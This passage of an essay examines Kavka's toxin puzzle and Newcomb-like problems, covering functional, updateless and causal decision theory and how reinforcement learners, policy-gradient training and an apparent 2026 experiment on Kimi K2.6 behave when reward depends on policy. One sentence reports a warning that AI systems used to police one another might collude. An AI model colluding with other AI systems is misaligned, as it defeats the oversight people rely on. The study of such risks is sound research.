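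As in the toxin puzzle, the man knows he has already received the benefit when the time comes to pay. One difference is that the driver wants the $1,000, whereas nobody gains if the woman drinks the toxin. Many people think the man should pay, though some may think so because they feel he owes the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares compare his case with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both full. They argue that the two problems have the same structure, but most people would take both boxes.

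The cases also differ when the detector makes a mistake. If the driver wrongly disbelieves an honest man, the man never reaches the city and never has to decide whether to pay. If the scanner misses a real intention, the woman still has to decide the next day whether to drink the vial.

### Comparing whole policies

Policy-level theories evaluate the rule that produces an act as well as the act itself. In *functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A different output would change her act and anything else that depends on the function, such as an accurate prediction of what she will do. In *updateless decision theory*, an agent chooses the policy she would have judged best before making her observations. Under either theory, the woman compares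 the outcomes for women who drink with the outcomes for women who don't.

Let q be the probability that the scanner is right about her. If her policy is to drink, she gets M − c when the scanner is right and −c when it is wrong. If her policy is to refuse, she gets nothing when it is right and M when it is wrong:

Drink: q(M − c) + (1 − q)(−c) = qM − c

Refuse: q × 0 + (1 − q)M = (1 − q)M

Drinking is the better policy when

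qM − c > (1 − q)M

2qM > M + c

q > ½ + c/(2M) = 0.5 + 10/200 = 0.55

| Accuracy of the scanner (q) | Policy of drinking | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 90 | 0 |

The scanner needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, because the prize far outweighs the harm from drinking. If the billionaire would also accept an intention to drink only if paid, that policy would be worth q(M − c), which is slightly better still, because she would never drink without being paid.

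All of this assumes that the scanner responds to her policy. Let a be the probability that it passes her if she is going to drink, and b the probability that it passes her if she isn't. Drinking is worth aM − c and refusing is worth bM, so drinking is better when a − b exceeds c/M, which is 0.1. Suppose the scanner only measures how firmly she repeats her resolution at midnight, and women who won't drink repeat it as firmly as women who will. Then a equals b, and refusing is better by 10, however precisely the scanner measures firmness.

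In an intermediate case, the scanner detects a state perfectly, and the woman is sure to be in that state if she will drink but has an 80% chance of being in it even if she won't. Drinking is then worth 100 − 10 = 90 and refusing is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. So the reward can favour drinking even when some people who won't drink are also in the state.

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, makes a similar calculation for a lie detector that tests what the agent says she intends. The detector recognises lies 80% of the time and true statements 90% of the time, and the illness is as bad as losing a tenth of the prize. On the scale used here, an agent who intends to drink and says so can expect 80. One who doesn't intend to drink can expect 10 if she admits it and 20 if she lies. Intending to drink therefore has the highest expected payoff, but Wapner agrees with Kavka that a rational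 person can't form that intention, so her best option is to lie and hope the detector misses it.

The algebra shows only which policy is worth having, and Kavka could agree that the woman would be better off with it. To answer him, policy-level theorists must also claim that an agent should act on the best policy even when she knows that another act would be better for her from then on.

Functional decision theorists also need to know why the scanner's reading correlates with the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Evidential decision theorists who accept the usual analysis don't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Functional decision theorists smoke, because the cancer doesn't depend on what they decide. But they take one box in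 Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has a model of their decision-making, and the model's output depends on the same function as their decision. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*, and compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that give the same answer to the same sum.

If the billionaire's scanner looked for a gene that happened to be common among people who drink toxins, a functional decision theorist would refuse to drink, because deciding to drink wouldn't give her the gene. A scanner that detects the intention itself is different, since the intention results from her deliberation.

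### Spohn's case for drinking under causal decision theory

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box and drink the toxin. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976 with the usual argument that nobody can help it if a predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to think this answer was self-pitying.

Spohn represents decisions with graphs whose arrows stand for causes. The usual graph of the toxin puzzle has one arrow from drinking to how the woman feels and another from the scanner's reading to the reward. Nothing connects drinking with the reading, so refusing to drink is the better choice. But this graph leaves out the decision itself, by which Spohn means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He adds it to make what he calls a *reflexive* model:

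```
                 ┌──> scanner's reading ──> reward
early decision ──┤
                 └──> drinking ──> illness
```

If the woman decides before midnight, her decision causes both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink brings her 100 − 10 = 90, while deciding not to drink brings her 0. Every arrow in the model is causal and runs forward in time, so a causal decision theorist can accept the model and should decide to drink.

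Spohn then shows how the reflexive model relates to the usual kind. When he removes the decision from the graph, he has to keep the information that it caused both the reading and the drinking, so he draws an arrow from the drinking to the reading. The arrow seems to run backwards in time, but Spohn describes it as a mere shadow of the common cause. It can't point the other way, because causal decision theorists treat an agent's acts as free choices and delete every arrow leading into them, which would erase the connection.

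Spohn's departure from causal decision theory is limited, as three versions of the smoking case show. If smoking causes cancer, one shouldn't smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person who has the desire may as well smoke. He departs from them when the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, because a rational person then shouldn't have the desire, and so won't smoke.

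Spohn's graph for Newcomb's problem differs in the same way from an earlier one by Ellery Eells. Eells thought that an unknown common cause produced both the prediction and the agent's decision. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about this cause from her act, so she should take both boxes. Spohn makes the decision itself the common cause, so she should take only one. When a reward depends on intentions, it therefore matters whether the detector responds to the decision or to something earlier that makes the decision likely, such as a stubborn temperament.

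Spohn admits to one weak point in his account of Newcomb's problem. The agent may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them, so it is hard to see how her decision could have influenced the prediction. He replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. The toxin puzzle doesn't have this problem, because the woman hears of the offer before the scan.

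Spohn's account of the toxin puzzle depends on a demanding idea of what counts as having decided. He says that anyone who has really decided intends to keep to the decision and refuses to reconsider it. If the woman in the puzzle expects to decide again in the afternoon, she hasn't yet decided from her own point of view. Kavka could accept all this and still doubt that a rational woman can make such a decision. Spohn's graph shows that an early decision would benefit her if she could make it for the sake of its effects, but not that she can. Spohn notes that his general approach contains elements of resolute choice, and his answer to the toxin puzzle seems to rely on them.

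### Which dependence each theory counts

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the theories within a single kind of model. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Their graph for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes also fits the toxin puzzle:

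```
decision rule ──> how the scanner responds ──> payment ──> payoff
decision rule ──> drinking ──> payoff
payment ──> drinking   (she sees whether she was paid)
```

A causal decision theorist imagines setting the value of "drinking" from outside the graph. This cuts the arrow from the decision rule to drinking, so the only effect left is the illness. An evidential decision theorist leaves the arrow in place, so drinking would be evidence about her rule, and her rule would be evidence about the payment. In Newcomb's problem, she takes one box because of this indirect path. In the toxin puzzle, she has already observed the payment, so drinking gives her no further evidence about it. A functional decision theorist sets the decision rule instead, without taking the payment as given. The rule then affects the payoff through both the payment and the illness.

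MacDermott and colleagues separate two features that functional decision theory combines. The first is *updatelessness*, choosing a decision rule without conditioning on what one has observed. The second is a logical notion of causation, on which changing what a program computes changes every copy of it. Separating them gives six possible theories. The table adds a case in which the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself. The toxin column follows from what MacDermott and colleagues say about transparent boxes.

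| Theory | What the agent supposes | Newcomb's problem | Toxin puzzle, after payment | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | She learns of her act, given what she has observed | One box | Refuse | Cooperate |
| Causal | She sets her act, given what she has observed | Both boxes | Refuse | Defect |
| Updateful functional | She sets her act and whatever logically depends on it, given what she has observed | One box | Refuse | Cooperate |
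| Updateless evidential | She learns of her decision rule | One box | Drink | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | She sets her own decision rule | One box | Drink | Defect |
| Functional | She sets the rule in every copy | One box | Drink | Cooperate |

In the toxin column, only updatelessness makes a difference. Logical causation matters when an agent has a copy elsewhere whose behaviour she can't physically affect. Here the scanner examines the woman's own brain, so her decision rule can physically affect its reading.

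Having the agent choose a rule rather than an act can also keep a problem consistent. Suppose a perverse woman drinks if and only if the billionaire hasn't paid her. If the scanner predicts that she will drink, she gets the money and doesn't drink, and if it predicts that she won't, she gets nothing and drinks. So no scanner can accurately predict her act. MacDermott and colleagues avoid such loops by letting predictions depend on the agent's rule, for example on what she would do if paid, which the scanner can predict correctly.

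They think these questions matter more for AI systems than for people. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, but other agents could copy or inspect an AI system's code or weights. Some safety proposals also rely on AI systems to police one another, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems that reason like cooperating twins might collude instead.

### Objections to logical dependence

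Functional decision theory requires an agent to imagine that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether unproven conjectures are false, even though the wrong answer may be contradictory. Schwarz counters in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when mathematicians assume something impossible in a proof, they accept whatever follows from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. Supposing that the function recommends taking both boxes would therefore imply that the opaque box is both empty and full.

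MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that predictors usually don't run anything like the agent's decision function. If Scottish people tended to take one box and English people tended to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where the agent was from. Functional decision theorists would have to treat the prediction as merely correlated with the agent's choice and take both boxes, even though the case for taking one never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* replies that taking one box follows if we assume that the agent and the predictor both depend on her decision procedure. This is correct, but it doesn't address cases where that assumption is false.

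There may also be no fact about whether two systems compute the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the same function as ours if foreigners use that sign for positive numbers, and a different function if they don't. Whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm may also depend on interpretation, in which case what the agent should do depends on interpretation too.

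Schwarz gives a case where functional decision theory seems to go wrong even if we can make sense of the dependence. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father followed the theory when facing the same choice. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends that he have children.

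None of these objections settles what the woman should do about the toxin. An updateless causal decision theorist would drink it. In the man's case, the same theorist could ignore the father, because the man's decision rule has no physical effect on what his father did.

### Objections to ignoring what one knows

MacAskill's best-known objection concerns updatelessness. In his case, Bomb, an agent has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, the predictor wrote that she had predicted the agent would take the right box, so she had put the bomb in the left. The agent is the last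 person in the universe and will never face a prediction again.

According to MacAskill, a functional decision theorist would take the left box and burn, because if her decision function had selected the left box, the simulation would almost certainly have selected it too, there would have been no bomb, and she would have saved $100. He thinks this choice violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what each option will bring her should take the best one. He thinks any plausible theory should respect this principle.

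A defender can reply that we should judge the policy by its expected outcome before the prediction is made. A policy of taking the right box costs $100 almost every time. A policy of taking the left box costs no money and carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, so it is better unless the agent values her life at more than $10²⁶. On this view, the woman who burns made a good bet and lost. But when she reads the note, she can still live by paying $100. Anyone who agrees with Bratman that agents can choose only among the alternatives still open to them will think she should pay.

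The case also doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw the note. If it didn't, a functional decision theorist could follow a policy of taking the left box when there is no note and the right box when a note warns of a bomb. The predictor's simulation would then have shown her taking the left box, and she could still save herself by taking the right box if the predictor made a mistake. The objection therefore works only if the simulation included the note.

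The paid woman also violates Guaranteed Payoffs if she drinks the toxin, since she knows that she is choosing 90 over 100. But she has already gained from her policy, whereas an agent whose policy is to take the left box in Bomb sees a bomb there only if the predictor has made a mistake. The equivalent case in the toxin puzzle is a woman who intends to drink but whose intention the scanner misses, so that she drinks without being paid and ends up with −10. Gauthier's 1994 test is whether keeping a commitment leaves an agent at least as well off as never having made it. By that test, the paid woman should drink and the woman facing the bomb should take the right box. So one can reject the recommendation to take the left box in Bomb and still think it rational to drink the toxin.

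Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, gives a more ordinary example. A blackmailer will ruin a man unless he makes a single payment of $1. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls refusing "insane", since the man is already being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

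Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on the claim that functional decision theorists get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on what we compare. Once the money is in the bank, a causal decision theorist ends up with 100 and a functional one with 90. If we include how often each gets the money, and the scanner is right 99% of the time, the causal decision theorist averages 1 and the functional one 89. The second comparison makes sense for an engineer designing an agent, but even then the answer depends on the environment, because someone might punish agents for using functional decision theory.

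Yudkowsky and Soares would call that environment unfair, because it punishes agents for how they decide rather than for what they decide or would decide. By this standard, Newcomb's predictor is fair, and so is a billionaire who pays for a state found only in people who will drink the toxin. It would be unfair to reward a purpose that made no difference to anything the agent would do, so the argument that functional decision theorists do better doesn't extend to such a reward.

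Schwarz suggests that a designer could also make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about. A causal decision theorist who would rather be ruined than give in has a good reason not to pay. Kavka excludes women with a similar pride from his puzzle, but a designer who wanted an agent to earn rewards for intentions could give it that pride.

The disagreement may partly be about what decision theory is for. In an exchange in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one side holds that decision theory is about which choices are sensible, not which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. The other side objects that this settles the argument by definition.

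One proposal for ending the dispute is to read policy-level theories as theories of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing to pay blackmailers, paying the driver in the city and drinking the toxin. An agent could therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. She would then behave much like a functional decision theorist, without having to believe that her act affects an earlier prediction or that it would be rational without the commitment. The recommendation in Bomb would remain, but as a result of a commitment that was a good bet when she made it.

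Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an action, it is also rational to act as though one had committed to it, so no separate act of commitment is needed. Causal decision theorists can accept the proposal for future cases, since a commitment made now can cause later predictors to treat them better. But a causal decision theorist who first hears of it after the scan has no reason to commit to drinking the toxin. She does have a reason before the midnight scan, but she can win the prize only if she expects her commitment to last through the next afternoon.

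## What learning agents do when reward depends on their policy

Kavka's woman would have to form her intention for the sake of the prize, whereas a program that learns by trial and error would only need its training to favour policies that lead to drinking the toxin.

To find out whether training does favour them, we need a model in which rewards can depend on the learner's policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), provide one, which they call a *Newcomblike decision process*. It has states, actions and a discount factor, like a Markov decision process. But the next state depends on the state s, the action a and the policy π, and so does the reward, R(s, a, s′, π), where s′ is the next state. Two agents can therefore do the same thing in the same situation and receive different rewards because they had different probabilities of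 doing it. (The extended environments of Alexander and colleagues, which run a copy of the agent, also make rewards depend on more than its actions.)

Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose maker tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving does better. The maker then sells a car that always drives carefully. Once people know this, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take much longer than they did in the test. The maker needed to compare a careful policy with an aggressive one, but the test compared only individual acts.

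Newcomb's problem becomes a process with a single state. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy takes only the opaque box, and let the predictor fill that box with probability p. In the units that Bell and colleagues use, the full box is worth 10 and the other box 5. Taking one box then has an expected reward of 10p, and taking both has 10p + 5. Taking both is better by 5 whatever p is. But the policy as a whole earns

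p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest, at 10, when p = 1.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners. Such a learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of how much reward each action a brings in each state. In a one-step problem, it updates the estimate after receiving a reward r:

Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr

The learning rate α determines how far one reward moves the estimate. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries others. An *ε-greedy* learner takes one of the other actions with a small probability ε. A *softmax* learner gives every action some probability, favouring those with higher estimates, and gradually reduces the randomness.

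A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it ever takes is a best action when we compute the rewards assuming the agent follows that policy. The term comes from philosophical decision theory, where a decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still looks best given that one has decided on it. A decision not to drink the toxin is ratifiable, but a firm decision to drink it is not, because once the woman has made that decision, the scanner has found her intention and she would do better not to drink.

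The main theorem applies to learners that meet two conditions. They must eventually take only the actions with the highest estimates, and if their policy settles down, their estimates must become accurate for that policy. If the policy of such a learner converges, the policy it converges to is ratifiable, at least in the states it keeps visiting. The idea of the proof is simple:

1. Suppose the learner settles on a policy that takes action a with some probability, although action b would bring more reward under that same policy.
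2. Since the policy has settled, the environment's responses to it have settled too, and the estimates approach the true values.
3. The estimate for b therefore ends up above the estimate for a, and stays there.
4. The learner then stops taking a, so it had not settled on that policy after all.

In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that converges to this policy earns 5, half of what it could have earned. Bell and colleagues prove that the standard algorithms Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA produce estimates accurate enough for the theorem to apply. This holds if rewards vary continuously with the policy, the learning rates are suitable and the learner keeps exploring.

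The last proviso matters because a learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition: the actions it still takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition. A learner that happened to take one box from the start, and never tried taking both, could therefore keep taking one box forever. It would do better than learners that explored more, but only because it never learned what the second box adds.

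Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Their example is Death in Damascus, a problem from decision theory. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the man's policy, is already waiting in one of the two cities. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the man is likely to stay, Aleppo is safer, and if he is likely to flee, Damascus is. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability ½, which is also the best policy. An ε-greedy learner can't adopt it, because it always takes one action much more often than the other, so its policy never converges.

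A softmax learner can mix its actions more evenly. In a version where dying in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, the ratifiable policy is to flee with probability ⅔, and simulated softmax learners reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem where softmax learners can't converge either, because they tend to move away from the only ratifiable policy when they are near it. They also simulated ε-greedy learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities as the learner, with a loss subtracting ten times as much reward as a win adds. The learners kept switching between moves, staying with each one for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that such learners never converge in this game, but they haven't proved it.

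### A learner offered the toxin prize

Bell and colleagues don't discuss the toxin puzzle. The derivation that follows isn't in their paper, but it uses their definitions.

Imagine that a program receives the billionaire's offer every day. Let p be the probability that its policy drinks the toxin. The scanner examines the policy at midnight and pays the prize with probability p, so the expected prize is Mp. The next afternoon, the program drinks or refuses:

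Expected reward for drinking: Mp − c

Expected reward for refusing: Mp

The average reward of the whole policy is

V(p) = p(Mp − c) + (1 − p)Mp = (M − c)p.

With M = 100 and c = 10, this is 90p.

| Probability of drinking (p) | Reward for drinking | Reward for refusing | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

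Refusing looks better by 10 in every row, so a learner whose estimates keep up with its policy will refuse more and more often. As it does, the scanner pays less often and both rewards fall, but the gap between them stays the same. The learner drives p to 0 and ends up earning nothing. Only p = 0 is ratifiable, so no learner covered by the theorem can settle anywhere else. A larger prize makes no difference, as with the woman who deliberates, but a pleasant drink would remove the problem.

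Some learners may never settle, however. Take an ε-greedy learner that drinks almost every day and values drinking at about 90. On the rare days when it refuses, it gets about 100, so its estimate for refusing eventually passes 90 and it switches to refusing. The scanner then hardly ever pays, and the estimate for refusing soon falls back below 90. The estimate for drinking has barely changed, because the learner has hardly drunk since switching, so it goes back to drinking. It could repeat this cycle indefinitely and spend most of its days drinking, which would earn it most of the prize, but only because its estimates are out of date. This is consistent with the theorem because the policy never converges.

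The derivation also assumes that the scanner responds to the program's *probability* of drinking, not to what it does that day. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016), the other party's prediction matches the learner's actual choice with a fixed probability, and unmodified learning algorithms learn to make the choice with the highest expected utility. If the scanner's prediction matched the program's actual choice 99% of the time, drinking would earn the familiar 89 on average and refusing would earn 1, so an ordinary learner would soon drink every day.

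So what the program learns depends on when it makes its random choice. If it draws its random number before midnight and can't draw again, the scanner can detect the result, and the program learns to drink. If it draws in the afternoon, the scanner can detect only the odds, and the program learns to refuse. The first program resembles Spohn's agent, who has decided and doesn't reconsider. But a program that can't draw again has no choice left in the afternoon. If its designer gave it a choice then and let it see the bank balance, it would learn that refusing is better by 10.

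### Policy gradients

Bell and colleagues leave open what happens to *policy-gradient* learners, which adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Language models are often trained this way. In the toxin case, we can find out by comparing the true slope of V with the slope the learner estimates.

The true slope has two parts. When p rises, the program drinks more often, which costs it c. The scanner also pays more often, whatever the program then does:

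dV/dp = (reward for drinking − reward for refusing) + (change in both rewards as p changes) = −c + M = 90

The standard estimate, known as REINFORCE, multiplies each reward by the slope of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. That slope is 1/p for drinking and −1/(1 − p) for refusing. Averaging over the two actions gives

p × (Mp − c) × 1/p − (1 − p) × Mp × 1/(1 − p) = (Mp − c) − Mp = −c = −10.

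The estimate leaves out M, the term for how the rewards change with the policy. In an ordinary environment M is zero, so leaving it out does no harm. Here, leaving it out gives the estimate the wrong sign, so the learner decreases p when it should increase p.

Many training methods for language models subtract the average reward of a group of attempts before each update. This doesn't help, because every attempt in the group comes from the same policy and therefore has the same p. Within the group, attempts in which the model refuses still earn c more reward than the others.

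### Training a language model against its copies

A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tests this on a large language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The model plays a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of itself with the same weights and the same prompt. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets 0. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. (In some prompts, a lone defector gets 10.)

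With the basic payoffs, this is the toxin case with M = 2 and c = 1. If the model cooperates with probability p, its average reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 for cooperating and 2p for defecting.

For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. They reinforced each answer by its score minus the group's average. If the model cooperates 90% of the time, the expected score is 0.8 for cooperating, 1.8 for defecting and 0.9 overall. Training therefore favours defection, even though every copy would get 0 if they all defected. The experimenters used 32 prompts and trained for 70 steps, by which point the model had stopped changing.

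In one prompt, two market stalls each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. At the start of training, Kimi went back and forth in its written reasoning but concluded that its copy at the other stall would make the same choice it did, so it held its price. By the end of training, it reasoned that slashing was better whatever the other stall did, and slashed its price.

The theory already predicted the defection, but the experimenters wanted to know whether training would also change which decision theory Kimi *endorses*. None of the training prompts mentioned decision theory, Newcomb's problem or the prisoner's dilemma by name. When asked an open question about the correct decision theory, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory after training, across 1,000 samples. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it answered "yes" in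 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 after.

The experimenters also used 130 questions from a benchmark of attitudes to decision theory. On these, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. On balance, about 32% of the purely evidential answers became purely causal. But on abstract questions, only 3 answers moved to the causal side, and 2 moved the other way. Most of the other 21 answers that became more causal were about copies, predictors or several parties, which are fairly close to what the model had trained on. The answers to the open question are better evidence that the change reaches abstract opinions.

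It is less clear how much this matters for models in use. The experimenters chose a simple, inexpensive setup to make the effect visible, and they think it very unlikely that companies train on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. In more varied multi-agent training, the pressure towards causal reasoning may be weaker and noisier, though there may also be much more such training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as their favourite 100 times out of 100, so their training did not make them advocates of causal decision theory. One of the benchmark's developers takes results like this as a sign that AI companies haven't yet done much of the relevant kind of training.

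A reader of the note also doubted that such questions reveal a model's real preferences. A model might name functional decision theory because people who ask about it tend to like it. This could explain models' answers before training, but it doesn't obviously explain why Kimi's answers changed.

The experimenters suggest that a developer who wanted copies to cooperate could reward each one for the team's total. Two cooperators would then earn 2 between them, while a cooperator and a defector would earn 1. This remedy is not available in the toxin puzzle, because the woman has no teammate whose gains she could share.

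### Comparing whole policies

A learner that compared policies instead of acts would learn to drink the toxin every day. If it tried p = 0, p = 0.5 and p = 1 for a while each, it would find that they earn 0, 45 and 90, and would choose p = 1. It wouldn't need to understand the scanner or hold any view about rationality.

Evolution strategies, an existing method, work roughly by making many slightly altered versions of a network's weights, running each version and moving the weights towards those that scored well. If a version drinks slightly more often, the scanner would also pay it slightly more often. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the average reward from 45 to 54, so the method would account for the term that REINFORCE omits. Readers of the Kimi note proposed using the method in prisoner's dilemmas, and pointed out that it helps only if the copy has the same altered weights as the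 player.

Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies and typically come to choose the best one they consider. Another approach they mention is to learn a function that predicts the reward of any policy. In principle this avoids the failures they describe, but they don't know how practical it is. One problem is the number of policies. A program that makes a yes-or-no choice in each of 20 situations has 2²⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. Unless it can generalise from one policy to another, it has to try each for long enough to average out luck.

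Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built agents that choose among whole policies in a different way. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every hypothesis about its environment and averages over them. The strongest guarantees for this approach assume that one of the hypotheses is true, which is unlikely if the environment contains predictors as complicated as the agent. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider some hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It calculates each policy's average reward under each of those hypotheses and picks the policy whose lowest average is highest.

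Suppose one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Someone may change both probabilities before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, so it always plays the second machine. A Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the possible settings, and could play either machine depending on the probabilities it assigns.

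The agent also needs a way to learn from observations without abandoning its plans. In an invented example of the difficulty, the agent considers two hypotheses, A and B, and a fair coin decides whether it gets to act. If it doesn't get to act, it receives a reward of 100 under A and 0 under B. If it does, it can choose X, which gives 0 under A and 40 under B, or Y, which gives 30 under A and 20 under B.

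| Plan | Average under A | Average under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose X | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 40 = 20 | 20 |
| Choose Y | ½ × 100 + ½ × 30 = 65 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10 | 10 |

Before the toss, X is the better plan. Once the coin has landed and the agent gets to act, the worst case is 0 for X and 20 for Y, so an agent that ignored the other branch would switch to Y. The infra-Bayesian agent adds the value of the branch that didn't occur to each hypothesis as a fixed amount, 50 under A and 0 under B. It therefore still compares 20 for X with 10 for Y, and keeps to X.

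Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque box. A predictor of accuracy α reads the agent's policy, and the agent compares policies that differ in how likely they are to take only the opaque box. Always taking only that box earns 10α on average, and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55. The threshold is the same as in the toxin puzzle because the smaller amount is again a tenth of the larger. The agent took one box above the threshold and both boxes below it, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible.

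This is a success for planning more than for learning, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The agent's caution about worst cases also seems to have had no effect, since there was only one environment to consider. Any agent that compared the average rewards of whole policies would have done the same.

A separate experiment tested learning on a problem with two slot machines, where rewards don't depend on the policy. In "risky" worlds, the machine that pays out more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned zero probability to risky worlds. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose what looked best. Regret is how much less an agent earned than it could have with full knowledge.

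| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations. Compared with a Bayesian agent with correct expectations, it did no better in risky worlds and much worse in safe ones. Aryal and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, restricted to small problems with a single state. They haven't yet shown an agent that learns from experience to take one box.

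### When an overseer computes the reward

So far, the reward has come directly from the environment, but a designer can instead have an overseer, a person or a program, score what the agent did. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory such an agent follows. The agent chooses the action it expects to score best, and the overseer's score is an estimate of how much good the action did. Both the agent and the overseer calculate an expected value, and each calculation can be causal or evidential.

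Whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's determines the agent's choice depends on what the overseer sees. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, the score reflects that amount, and knowing which action the agent took would not change the score. An agent that uses evidential decision theory then takes one box and an agent that uses causal decision theory takes both, whichever theory the overseer holds.

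Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer scores one box at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and both boxes at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. A causal overseer uses the same probability that the box is full in both cases. If that probability is ½, the scores are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. Any agent that wants a high score will do what the overseer's theory recommends, whatever its own theory is. A designer who wants the overseer's theory to determine the agent's choices in such problems should therefore have the overseer give the score before it observes the results. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate, which may slow down learning.

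Oesterheld considers only single decisions by agents that already have a model of the world. But his distinction suggests a way to teach the learner in the toxin case to drink. Suppose the overseer sees only whether the learner drank, and believes its policy is either always to drink or never to drink. An evidential overseer will score drinking at 90 and refusing at 0. These scores depend on the act alone, so an ordinary value-based learner will learn to drink.

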